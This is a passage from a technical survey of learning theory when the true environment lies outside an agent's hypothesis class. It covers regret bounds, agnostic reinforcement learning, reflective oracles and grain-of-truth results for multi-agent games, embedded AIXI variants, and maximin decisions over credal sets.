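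The policy plays Y as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Once an observation breaks this pattern, it plays X forever. If both observations are equally likely, the pattern continues each round with probability 1/2, and the policy plays Y twice on average. This average is at most 2.2 rounds for every bandit in the class, so the policy has very low regret on all of them. But if the true environment alternates between 0 and 1 forever, the policy always plays Y and its regret is $T$.

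The agent can still fail when the environment has random noise. Another version of the policy plays Y as long as the numbers of 0s and 1s among the first $n$ observations differ by at most $\sqrt n$, and at most $\sqrt n$ of those observations repeat the previous one. Long histories like this are still extremely unlikely in any bandit, but an environment that mostly alternates between 0 and 1 can produce them.

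A broader class only changes the pattern that triggers the failure. The class of all communicating environments with finitely many hidden states includes the alternating one, so the policy must handle that environment. But the policy can still fail when the observation is 1 exactly in the rounds whose number is divisible by no square above 1, because every hypothesis in the class gives a long sequence of this kind a very low probability. This pattern is more worrying than an arbitrary random string because it has a simple rule that a real environment might follow.

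The construction shows that low regret inside a class does not guarantee reasonable behavior outside it. It does not show that any standard algorithm has this flaw, and Matolcsi finds the example somewhat contrived. A Bayes-optimal agent would avoid this mistake if it knew that its actions could not affect the observations and if at least one hypothesis gave positive probability to every finite sequence. Replacing Y with X in any situation would then raise its expected reward.

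Matolcsi's second example concerns a Bayes-optimal agent without that knowledge. Playing Y incurs a loss of 1 and playing X incurs none, but each observation of 1 now adds a loss of 10. The agent's actions don't affect the observations, so it should always play X. However, its prior includes hypotheses under which playing Y for a while leads to a long series of 0s later.

The observations then spell out, in Morse code, a promise that the agent will receive 1,000 rounds of 0s if it plays Y until round 1,000. The agent complies, but the 0s do not arrive. It then receives an apology and the same offer for round 10,000. The failure of the first promise need not make the second less probable, because the prior can contain a separate hypothesis for each promise. If all other hypotheses make such messages very unlikely, the hypothesis that the current promise is true can have a probability of at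 least 1/2.

At round $t$, the agent compares a loss of 1 now with the possibility of avoiding a loss of 10 at about round $10t$. It plays Y as long as $\tfrac12\cdot 10\,\gamma^{9t}>1$, or until about round $0.18/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9999$, that is round 1,788. These rounds carry about 16 per cent of the total discount weight, and this share stays the same as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the agent's average regret does not vanish.

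No hypothesis in this example contains a trap, since each promised reward lasts a limited time. The class is learnable and every member can have positive prior weight, so the agent would do well in any environment in the class. It fails because the true environment, where one promised reward after another fails to arrive, is outside the class.

The example still needs an unusual prior. Under a universal prior, the hypothesis that the messages are true should have little advantage over the hypothesis that the agent will be rewarded for doing the opposite. Normalized Solomonoff induction provably learns to predict selected bits, which makes this failure seem less likely, but the theorem covers only prediction. Matolcsi leaves open whether an agent that expects large future rewards would be equally safe.

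### Competing with the best action in hindsight

In the simplest sequential version of agnostic learning, an adversary sets the reward of each of $K$ actions in every round, and the benchmark is the single action with the highest total reward. The agent must randomize, because an adversary who could predict its choices could give each one a reward of 0.

If the agent sees what every action would have paid, it can use the Hedge algorithm. Hedge chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta G_a}$, where $G_a$ is the action's total reward so far and $\eta$ controls how strongly the agent reacts to it. The sum of these weights starts at $K$ and ends at $e^{\eta G^*}$ or more, where $G^*$ is the total reward of the best action. In each round it grows by a factor of at most $e^{\eta\bar r_t+\eta^2/8}$, where $\bar r_t$ is the agent's expected reward. Taking logarithms gives

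$$G^*-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar r_t\le\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}=\sqrt{\frac{T\ln K}{2}}\quad\text{for }\eta=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln K}{T}}.$$

For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 107.

Exp3 adapts Hedge to an adversarial bandit, in which the agent sees only the reward of the action it takes. The algorithm estimates that action's loss by dividing the shortfall from a reward of 1 by the probability of choosing the action. If an action chosen with probability 0.1 gives a reward of 0.4, its estimated loss is 0.6/0.1 = 6, and the estimated loss of every other action is 0. These estimates are correct on average, but they vary more than direct observations. The regret bound rises to $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$, or 679 in the same example.

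Bayesian prediction is Hedge with $\eta=1$ and a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability a hypothesis gave to the outcome, so it also has an agnostic guarantee. *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* (Ryabko, 2019) notes that, for a countable class, the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any hypothesis $\nu$ in the class by at most $\log_2(1/w(\nu))$ bits, whatever produced the data.

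Laplace's rule mixes uncountably many biases, but it too has a guarantee. After $N$ tosses it has lost at most $\log_2(N+1)$ bits more than the best fixed bias. This bound is 20 bits for the first 20 runs of the coin. Over those runs the best fixed bias itself loses about 963,000 bits, only 8 per cent less than a predictor that assumes a fair coin. Laplace's rule therefore predicts badly despite its guarantee, because every fixed bias predicts badly.

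For uncountable classes, Bayesian mixtures can lack even this guarantee. Ryabko constructs a class with one expert for each infinite sequence of 0s and 1s in which 1s have frequency $p$. Each expert assigns probability $p$ to 1 and $1-p$ to 0 as long as the data match its sequence, and after any mismatch it predicts the symbol 2 forever.

With $p=0.11$, the right expert loses about 0.5 bits per symbol. Identifying that expert among the others adds another 0.5 bits per symbol to the mixture's loss, on average over the sequences. Over 10,000 symbols, the mixture loses about 10,000 bits and the right expert about 5,000. A predictor that models the symbols as flips of a coin with bias 0.11 also loses only about 5,000 bits, but it isn't one of the experts. Every Bayesian mixture of the experts therefore has regret proportional to $T$ on some sequence, although a predictor with sublinear regret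 exists.

Ryabko recommends making the class large enough to contain the truth, even if the learner's average loss then never falls to zero. For example, a class can allow a coin's bias to change at arbitrary times. The learner can discover the bias between changes but cannot foresee the next change. He proves that for any class, however large, and any given predictor, some Bayesian mixture has a total loss at most about $8\log_2 n$ bits higher than the predictor's after $n$ symbols, provided the truth is in the class. Finding a suitable prior is a separate problem.

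### Rewards that depend on past actions

Comparison with the best action in hindsight becomes misleading when earlier actions affect later rewards. Suppose a farmer chooses between a demanding crop and a restorative one each season. The payoff depends on the previous crop, and the field starts out restored:

| Last season's crop | Demanding crop now | Restorative crop now |
|---|---|---|
| Restorative | 1 | 0.6 |
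| Demanding | 0.2 | 0 |

Hindsight regret compares a farmer's earnings with what the other crop would have earned if the field's condition in each season were unchanged. A farmer who always plants the demanding crop earns 200.8 over 1,000 seasons. This farmer has no regret, because the restorative crop would have earned only 0.6 in total in the same exhausted field. A farmer who always plants the restorative crop earns 600 but has a regret of 400, because the demanding crop would have earned 1 in each season in the restored field.

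An algorithm that minimizes hindsight regret therefore learns to exhaust the field. Each restorative planting adds at least 0.2 to its regret, so Exp3's regret bound of 527 over 100,000 seasons allows at most about 2,600 such plantings on average.

Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed policy regret as a remedy in 2012. Let $r_t(a_1,\ldots,a_t)$ be the reward in round $t$ after the actions $a_1,\ldots,a_t$. Policy regret is

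$$\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a,\ldots,a)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a_1,\ldots,a_t)\Big].$$

The benchmark now takes the same action from the start, and the environment reacts to it. By this measure, the farmer who exhausts the field has a regret of 399.2 and the other farmer has none.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari showed that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret if the environment can remember everything, because an early mistake can be permanent. In Hutter's left-right pair, both actions give reward 0 forever after a wrong first step, so hindsight regret is at most 1, but policy regret is $T$.

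If rewards depend on only the last few actions, the agent can divide time into blocks of $\tau$ rounds, use Exp3 to choose an action for each block and repeat that action throughout the block. Only the rewards in the first few rounds of a block then depend on actions from the previous block. Ignoring constants, these rounds add about $T/\tau$ to the regret. Exp3 also has fewer decisions to learn from, each covering $\tau$ rounds, which adds about $\sqrt{T\tau}$. With $\tau=T^{1/3}$, the total is of order $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, blocks of 100 give a policy regret of about 20,000, or 0.02 per round.

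### Agnostic reinforcement learning

A single repeated action is a weak benchmark when the right action depends on the situation, so agnostic reinforcement learning compares the agent with the best policy in a class $\Pi$. Kosoy and Pathak point out that treating each policy as a bandit arm makes regret grow with the square root of the number of policies. For a million policies, Exp3's regret bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about 28 million rounds.

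Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, study Markov decision processes with episodes of $H$ steps, $A$ actions, $S$ states and a total reward of at most 1 per episode. The agent must find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in $\Pi$, but nothing guarantees that $\Pi$ contains an optimal policy. A known lower bound shows that for some classes, the number of samples must be at least of order

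$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\,|\Pi|,\,SA\}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Three simple methods each come close to one of the three terms. The agent can try every policy, learn about every state separately, or act at random and judge each policy by the episodes in which all the actions agreed with it. With two actions and 20 steps, about one random episode in a million agrees with a given deterministic policy. In a problem with many states and many policies, all three methods can be impractical.

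Some large classes are still easy to learn. Suppose each policy takes action 1 in exactly one state and action 0 in all others. An episode under such a policy contains action 1 at most once, however many states there are. The agent can estimate the value of every policy in the class by sampling episodes from $H$ policies, each of which takes action 1 at a different step. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in $H$.

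Jia and colleagues generalize this with the spanning capacity. They count the state-action pairs that some policy in $\Pi$ can reach at a given step of a deterministic environment. The spanning capacity is the largest such count over all steps and all deterministic environments. It is $H+1$ in the example above. The agent can check only one of these pairs per episode, so if an adversary hides a reward at one of them, the agent needs a number of episodes proportional to the capacity to find it.

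If the agent has a simulator that can start from any state, the spanning capacity determines the number of samples it needs up to factors of $H$ and $\ln|\Pi|$, but this is no longer true without the simulator. Jia and colleagues construct an environment with so many combination locks that the agent almost never meets the same one twice, and it cannot tell from its observations whether it has entered a wrong digit. A simulator would let the agent return to a lock. Without one, it needs exponentially many episodes, more than any polynomial in the spanning capacity, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

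They prove a positive result for policy classes with an additional "sunflower" structure. Such a class has a core of policies, and every other policy departs from the core only by passing through certain special states. If the core, the number of special states and the spanning capacity are all small, a polynomial number of ordinary episodes is enough for learning.

Expert advice does not always help. According to *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent can avoid the dependence on spanning capacity if the expert's policy belongs to $\Pi$. Otherwise, the agent needs at least a number of queries proportional to the capacity, even when the best policy in $\Pi$ earns as much as the expert. Human experts seldom follow a policy in $\Pi$.

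Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, examine how much agnostic learning benefits from stronger access to the environment. They prove that agnostic learning is not tractable in general even when the agent can start from a reset distribution that covers the states the policies can reach. Their lower bound applies to deterministic algorithms that output a policy in $\Pi$.

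In the construction, the reset distribution gives weight 1/4 to states on the path to a lock's reward, 1/2 to states where the final reward is decided by a coin toss, and 1/4 to distractor states that the agent cannot reach from the normal start. The right sequence of actions always earns 1 from the first group and 0 from the distractors. Its average reward is $\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot 0=\tfrac12$, the same as for every wrong sequence, so starting from the reset distribution gives the agent no information about the right sequence.

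If the agent can also return to any state it has seen, it can test the same state repeatedly and distinguish the path from the distractors. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that with both kinds of access, and a somewhat stronger coverage condition, agnostic learning needs only polynomially many samples in Block MDPs. In a Block MDP, a small number of hidden states generates the observations, and each observation comes from only one of them. Their algorithm builds a small model that reproduces the value of every policy in $\Pi$ to within $\varepsilon$, without learning the distribution of the observations.

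Such access is realistic for a game or a simulated robot. An agent in the physical world can rarely return to an earlier state, so the positive results for it depend mainly on special structure in the policy class.

### Whether the truth can be among the hypotheses

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that non-realizability is unavoidable in the real world. Appel and Kosoy point out that the world is more complex than the agent, and the post adds that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis more complex than itself. It also quotes Kosoy's remark that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

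A commenter questions whether a learner must be able to simulate its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function assigns a number to every graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them. One hypothesis is that the number is the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another, and the other is that it is the size of the largest group in which no two points are connected. Both quantities are NP-hard to compute, but a learner that can choose which graph to ask about can tell the hypotheses apart with one question. If it asks about ten points with a line between every pair, the answer is 10 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second.

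The commenter concludes that how hard a class is to learn must depend on the class as a whole, not on how hard its individual members are to compute. The respondent accepts this but considers it mostly immaterial because, outside contrived examples, classes that are feasible to learn rarely contain hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. Designers use a learner because they do not know enough about the world, or cannot write down all they know, so they need a broad class. The respondent finds it extremely implausible that such a class could be possible to specify, feasible to learn and still contain an exact description of the universe.

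The graph example shows that a learner can identify the truth without being able to simulate it. But identifying the function does not enable the learner to predict its value for a large new graph, so it is of little help to an agent that must act on such predictions. The case for unavoidable non-realizability therefore rests on a judgment about what designers can do in practice rather than on a theorem. That judgment is plausible for agents with limited computing power, but it concerns only exact descriptions. A class might still contain an approximation good enough for most decisions, although the breakdown example shows that the nearest hypothesis may not be good enough.

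## Agents that must model themselves and one another

An environment that contains other learning agents is especially hard to include in a hypothesis class. The other agents' actions depend on what they expect the agent to do, so an exact hypothesis about them must also account for how they model the agent. If the class is broad enough, this requirement can lead to a contradiction.

### The diagonal argument

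No program can take the description of any program and always report correctly, after a finite time, which of two actions that program will take. If such a program $P$ existed, someone could write a program $D$ that runs $P$ on $D$'s own description and then takes the action that $P$ did not report. A standard construction gives $D$ access to its own description, so $P$'s report about $D$ would be false. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, compare this to the liar's paradox.

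Predicting probabilities does not help if $D$ can compute them. $D$ then takes whichever action $P$ assigns the lower probability, so $P$ never assigns the action taken a probability above 1/2. Over 20 rounds, $P$ assigns the actual sequence of actions a probability of at most one in a million.

An agent can have good reason to behave like $D$. In the game of matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice gets a reward of 1 if the pennies match, and Bob gets 1 if they differ. If Bob can compute which side Alice expects him to show, he wins every round by showing the other side.

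The argument assumes that the predictor is computable, gives a definite answer about every program, and is available to the program it predicts. AIXI avoids the contradiction because its hypotheses cover only computable environments and AIXI itself is incomputable, so it never has to predict an agent like itself. The first examples in game theory avoid it by using classes too small to contain a program like $D$. Reflective oracles, a more recent construction, give up computability and sometimes answer at random.

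### Best replies outside the class

An agent's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive weight to the true environment, including the policies of the other agents. Suppose Alice and Bob each believe that the other either always shows heads or always shows tails. Both show heads in the first round, so each concludes that the other always shows heads. Alice keeps showing heads to match him, and Bob switches to tails to avoid matching her. In the second round Alice sees tails after heads, which has probability zero under both of her hypotheses. Her hypothesis class doesn't include Bob's policy, which is to learn her side and show the opposite. Bob's class doesn't include Alice's policy of learning his side and matching it either, though so far her play looks the same as always showing heads.

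Adding the missing policy to Alice's class does not solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that the larger class changes Alice's beliefs and may change her best reply. Bob's class must then include her new reply, which may change his best reply, and so on. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class that contains the Bayes-optimal policies of agents who use it.

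Small classes of this kind exist. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, let each player receive 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 1 and the other player 0. Let $g_t$ be the policy that cooperates until step $t$ and defects from then on, but starts defecting permanently before step $t$ if the other player defects. The class also includes $g_\infty$, which never defects first. If a player with discount factor 0.99 is sure that the opponent follows $g_{10}$, the best reply is $g_9$, which defects one step earlier. For any prior over the class, some best reply is also in the class, because the first defection ends cooperation for good and the player only has to decide when to defect.

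Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that this class loses the property if one adds tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action. Suppose the player gives weight 0.8 to $g_{10}$ and 0.2 to tit-for-tat. It can then cooperate for nine steps, defect at step 10, and return to cooperation if the opponent cooperated at step 10, which only tit-for-tat would do. This plan earns more than any policy in the enlarged class, because none of those policies defects before its opponent does and later returns to cooperation.

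### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ this way. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players with a grain of truth learn to play approximately according to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

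Their theorem covers a game that the same players repeat forever. Each player knows its own rewards, sees everyone's actions and maximizes expected discounted reward under its beliefs. The theorem assumes that each player's beliefs give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the players' true policies. This holds if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth. Then, for every $\varepsilon>0$, with probability 1 there is a time after which the probabilities of future play are close to those of some $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

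The proof uses a result by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins from 1962. Let $\mu$ be the true distribution over histories and $\xi$ a player's beliefs. If $\xi(h)\ge c\,\mu(h)$ for every history $h$ and some constant $c>0$, then with $\mu$-probability 1

$$\sup_A\big|\xi(A\mid h_t)-\mu(A\mid h_t)\big|\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$ and $A$ ranges over all events in the rest of the game. Each player's forecasts of the whole future therefore become accurate, and a best reply to an accurate forecast is nearly a best reply to what the others will really do.

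The theorem requires only that each player's beliefs allow for what the others do. The players do not need to know one another's rewards. Leike and colleagues wrote that each player must also know that the others are Bayesian, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrects this.

### Two impossibility results

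John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that large classes cannot have several desirable properties at once. His result covers repeated games in which no action is weakly dominant, meaning at least as good as the alternatives whatever the opponent does. A player must also be able to guarantee less by choosing an action first than by replying to the opponent's action. In matching pennies these guarantees are 0 and 1. Wyeth and colleagues list four conditions that no class of policies can meet together in such a game:

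- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- Caution and symmetry: simple changes to a policy, such as swapping the names of two actions, give another policy in the class.
- Purity: there is an $\varepsilon>0$ such that for every randomizing policy, the class has a deterministic policy that takes only actions to which the randomizing policy gives probability above $\varepsilon$.
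- Consistency: each player always has an $\varepsilon$-best reply in the class.

Matching pennies illustrates why these conditions conflict. Suppose Alice's best reply to her beliefs is a deterministic policy. By symmetry, the class also contains a policy for Bob that always shows the opposite side to Alice's, so she loses every round against it. But if she had learned to predict Bob, she would match his penny and win. The purity condition extends the conflict to classes with randomizing policies.

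Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached another negative conclusion in 2001. They add a small random number from a continuous distribution to each reward in the game. In matching pennies, a player who maximizes expected reward randomizes only if both actions have exactly the same expected reward, which has probability zero after this change. Both players therefore act deterministically. If each also learned to predict the other, both would choose the winning action, but only one can win a round. With probability 1, the players fail to learn to predict each other and do not converge to a Nash equilibrium.

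### Reflective oracles

An oracle is a device that a program can query even though no program could compute its answers. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may use the same oracle. Each query consists of a program $T$ that can toss coins, an input $x$ and a threshold $p$. In the version for programs that output 0 or 1, the oracle must return

- 1 if $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$;
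- 0 if $T$ outputs 0 on input $x$ with probability greater than $1-p$.

In all other cases it may return either answer, possibly at random.

The random answers resolve the paradox. Suppose $D$ asks the oracle whether $D$ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle returns 1 with probability $q$, then $D$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were above 1/2, then $1-q$ would be below 1/2 and the oracle would have to return 0 with certainty, which is a contradiction. If $q$ were below 1/2, the oracle would have to return 1 with certainty, which is also a contradiction. So $q=1/2$, and $D$ outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where the definition permits any answer. For a threshold of 0.7, the oracle would have to return 1 with probability 0.3.

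The oracle also handles programs that may never produce an output. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must return 1 for thresholds below 0.5 and 0 for thresholds above 0.7. In the stricter version that Wyeth and colleagues use, the answer changes at a single point in between. If that point is 0.6, the oracle has in effect divided the missing 0.2 equally between the two outputs. A binary search can narrow the point down to an interval of about 0.001 with ten queries.

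*Reflective Oracles* proves that such an oracle exists but does not construct one. Leike and colleagues construct one as the limit of a computation. At stage $k$, an algorithm assigns provisional answer probabilities to the first $k$ queries, runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps and checks for contradictions. If it finds that no extension of the current assignment is consistent, it goes back and changes earlier answers. Each stage has finitely many options, so the algorithm goes back to it only finitely often. Each answer therefore converges, but nobody can tell from the computation how close it is to its final value. Functions that an algorithm can approximate in this way are called limit-computable.

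### A class that contains its own learners

Leike and colleagues use a reflective oracle to build a large class of environments with a grain of truth. The class contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can generate, where the oracle fills in any missing probability. It also contains the Bayesian mixture over its members. A program with the oracle can therefore calculate, to any precision, the value $V(a)$ that a Bayes-optimal agent expects after action $a$.

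Choosing the better action is harder than calculating values. If two actions have exactly equal values, more precision never reveals the tie, so a program that waits until it knows which is better may wait forever. The agent instead constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this exceeds 1/2. If the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.62 and 0.60, the probability is 0.51, so the oracle returns 1 and the agent takes $\alpha$. In a tie the oracle may return either answer, but both actions are then optimal. A program with the oracle can therefore carry out a Bayes-optimal policy, and the class includes environments that contain other Bayesian agents of equal power.

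Wyeth and colleagues explain that this class escapes Nachbar's result because it lacks purity. Given a numbered list of all programs, a policy can query the oracle at step $t$ for the action program $t$ would take, then take the other action. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so there is a step at which it and this policy never take the same action.

Foster and Young's result does not apply to this class because its games have computable rewards, which excludes arbitrary real-valued changes. The oracle also influences the players' beliefs through the probability it assigns to programs that never halt. This can make two actions exactly equal in value, which lets Bayesian players randomize in matching pennies. The solution thus depends on ties that a small random change to the rewards would break.

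### Convergence in known and unknown games

Wyeth and colleagues say the 2016 paper focused on unknown games and did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They solve it by proving that in any infinitely repeated game with computable rewards, Bayesian players who know the game and model one another's policies with the reflective class approach the play of an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies with a discount factor close to 0, each player ends up showing heads about half the time.

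If the players do not know the game, a grain of truth is no longer enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Alice repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails, while Bob always shows heads. Alice wins two-thirds of the rounds and Bob one-third. Each could win every round by learning the other's pattern, but each has a dogmatic prior and expects any deviation to bring a reward of 0 forever, so neither deviates. Both players are Bayes-optimal, and both priors give positive weight to the truth.

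Thompson sampling explores enough to avoid this. Its guarantee for countable classes applies here because each player's environment, including the other players, belongs to the reflective class. Wyeth and colleagues show that Thompson sampling is computable with the oracle if the prior weights sum to 1 and a program with the oracle can calculate them to any precision. So in every computable game, for every $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that a player's policy is an $\varepsilon$-best reply tends to 1. The game does not have to repeat, and the players need not know at the start that anyone else exists. With a suitable oracle, their policies are limit-computable.

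These theorems give no rate of convergence, and an equilibrium may be bad for everyone. Two Bayesian players who use the policies $g_t$ in the prisoner's dilemma may cooperate forever and earn 0.6 a round, or end up defecting forever and earn 0.2. In an unknown game, a best reply is only the best from the player's current position, which may already be a trap. Players may also remain wrong about what would follow actions they never take, such as whether a threat that deters everyone from an action is real.

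All players must also use the same reflective oracle, because different oracles can fill in missing probabilities differently. Wyeth and colleagues find this critical assumption hard to justify for real agents, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Kosoy and Pathak still consider it an open problem to find a general and natural class with a grain of truth, despite the progress with reflective oracles. The reflective class is general, but it is hard to call natural because the players must share an incomputable oracle.

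### An agent outside its world

AIXI's hypotheses describe only the source of its percepts (its observations and rewards), and its own computation takes place outside that source. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and never worries that the game might rewrite their mind.

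A machine in the physical world doesn't have this protection. Its computation uses energy and gives off heat, and other agents may inspect or alter its program. Suppose a trading partner deals only with machines whose programs visibly commit them to deliver the goods. None of AIXI's actions can replace its own formula, so it cannot make this commitment even if it would gain from doing so. The model also assumes that AIXI will keep choosing actions by the same formula, whatever happens to the machine that runs it.

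One remedy is to predict actions in the same way as percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study this variant, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's universal mixture to the complete sequence of alternating actions and percepts. To evaluate an action, the agent adds it to the history and uses the mixture to predict the next percept.

In ordinary AIXI, the weights of the hypotheses change only when a percept arrives. In joint AIXI, they also change when the agent acts, because a hypothesis gains weight if it predicted the action. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, the agent goes left with probability 0.9 and receives a reward with probability 0.8, whichever way it goes. Under the second, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. Going left raises the weight of the first hypothesis to 0.9 and the expected reward to 0.74, while going right gives an expected reward of 0.26.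 The agent therefore prefers left, although neither hypothesis says that the direction affects the reward. The agent is following evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would be evidence for. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects and would be indifferent.

### Which complaints survive

Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that joint AIXI would fail. Wyeth and Hutter test this assumption in a simple environment where each percept copies the action just taken. They adapt the sequence that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had used to show that the universal mixture can miss a copying rule. If the actions follow this sequence, the joint mixture infinitely often assigns the correct percept a probability below some fixed number less than 1. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence of correct percepts therefore tends to zero. AIXI's ordinary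 mixture always assigns that sequence at least a fixed positive probability, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses.

Normalizing the mixture removes the failure. For every deterministic computable environment that keeps producing percepts, the probability that the normalized mixture assigns to the correct percept tends to 1, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether this extends to random environments is still an open question.

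The negative result also assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter assume this because joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so they lack useful guarantees about the actions it will take. Joint AIXI may never choose the harmful sequence of actions. The complaint that an agent cannot learn if it treats its own actions as part of the world therefore holds only for the unnormalized mixture and specially chosen actions. Their theorems concern prediction, so they do not show whether AIXI can reason about changes to its own program.

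Wyeth and Hutter favor a version of AIXI that has a reflective oracle and whose hypotheses can include agents like itself. Since its hypothesis class now includes its own behavior, there is no reason to treat its actions as an adversary's. But it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to its own program. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further with a model in which the agent is only a collection of bits inside the environment's computation. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

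Reflective oracles also help Self-AIXI, whose guarantees require its hypotheses to include its own policy. Wyeth and colleagues prove that this requirement is met when the hypotheses are the policies computable with a reflective oracle.

### Embedded universal predictive intelligence

Meulemans and colleagues base a theory of multiple agents on self-prediction. Their embedded Bayesian agents have hypotheses about "universes". A universe combines an environment with the agent's own policy, so it assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The environment may contain other learning agents.

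Such an agent can use its own behavior as evidence about others, since two agents may be copies of the same program or may have found similar solutions to the same task. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma above once, and each believes that the other will make the same choice with probability $q$, whichever choice it makes. Cooperating has an expected reward of $0.6q$ and defecting has an expected reward of $0.2q+(1-q)$, so cooperating is better if $q$ exceeds 5/7. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own always defects, since defecting adds at least 0.2 to its reward whatever the other does.

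In the universal version of the theory, the hypothesis class contains all computable universes, and simpler universes have more prior weight. The prior therefore favors universes with similar agents, without any special assumption. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, and a second copy takes only 20 more. A universe with two copies then takes far fewer bits to describe than a universe with the first agent and a particular unrelated one, which takes another 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

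Agents that predict themselves and one another need a hypothesis class that satisfies the grain-of-truth condition. Meulemans and colleagues prove the existence of a Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose agents use the same predictor. They present it as an alternative to reflective oracles. When the grain-of-truth condition holds, the agents' predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history that actually occurs.

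The agents then converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, up to a small error $\varepsilon$. Each agent's policy is a best reply to its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to other agents' choices. These beliefs can be false. Suppose an agent cooperates in every round because it thinks its opponent would otherwise defect, when the opponent would cooperate regardless. Defecting would earn the agent 1 a round instead of 0.6, but it never tries defecting, so it never sees evidence against its belief. Convergence to an embedded equilibrium, in which the policies are optimal given the agents' true similarities, requires additional conditions.

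## Sets of probabilities in place of a single prior

An agent often cannot form an exact hypothesis about other learners, or about a world more complex than itself. It can instead use hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified. The agent then assigns no single probability to what happens in that part, which is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Economists and statisticians had studied decisions under such uncertainty long before Kosoy and Appel applied the idea to learning agents.

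### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each color, while the numbers in urn B are unknown. A person can win $100 by guessing the color of a ball drawn at random from one of the urns. Experimenters have found that people don't care which color they bet on, but prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No probability distribution fits these preferences, because red and black in urn B would each need a probability below one half, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

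Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain the preference by supposing that people have too little information about urn B to form one prior, so they consider a set of priors and value each bet by its lowest expected utility in the set. Suppose someone thinks that the share of red balls in urn B lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and values money in proportion to its amount. Either bet on urn B is then worth $30, and either bet on urn A is worth $50. This maximin rule takes the minimum over distributions, not over outcomes, so a bet on urn A is worth its known expected value even though it can pay nothing.

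The shares from 0.3 to 0.7 form a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. The shares at most 0.25 or at least 0.75 do not form a convex set, because an even mixture of 0.25 and 0.75 gives 0.5, which is outside the set. Adding the missing mixtures never changes a worst-case value, because the expected value under a mixture is never below the lowest expected value among its components.

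### The axioms behind maximin

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the maximin rule from conditions on preferences between acts. An act assigns a lottery over outcomes to every possible state of the world, and a constant act assigns the same lottery to every state. They assume five axioms:

- Weak order: the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- Continuity: if $f$ is better than $g$ and $g$ is better than $h$, then some mixture of $f$ and $h$ is better than $g$ and another is worse.
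- Monotonicity: if $f$ is at least as good as $g$ in every state, then $f$ is at least as good as $g$ overall.
- Certainty-independence: mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportion, does not change which one is better.
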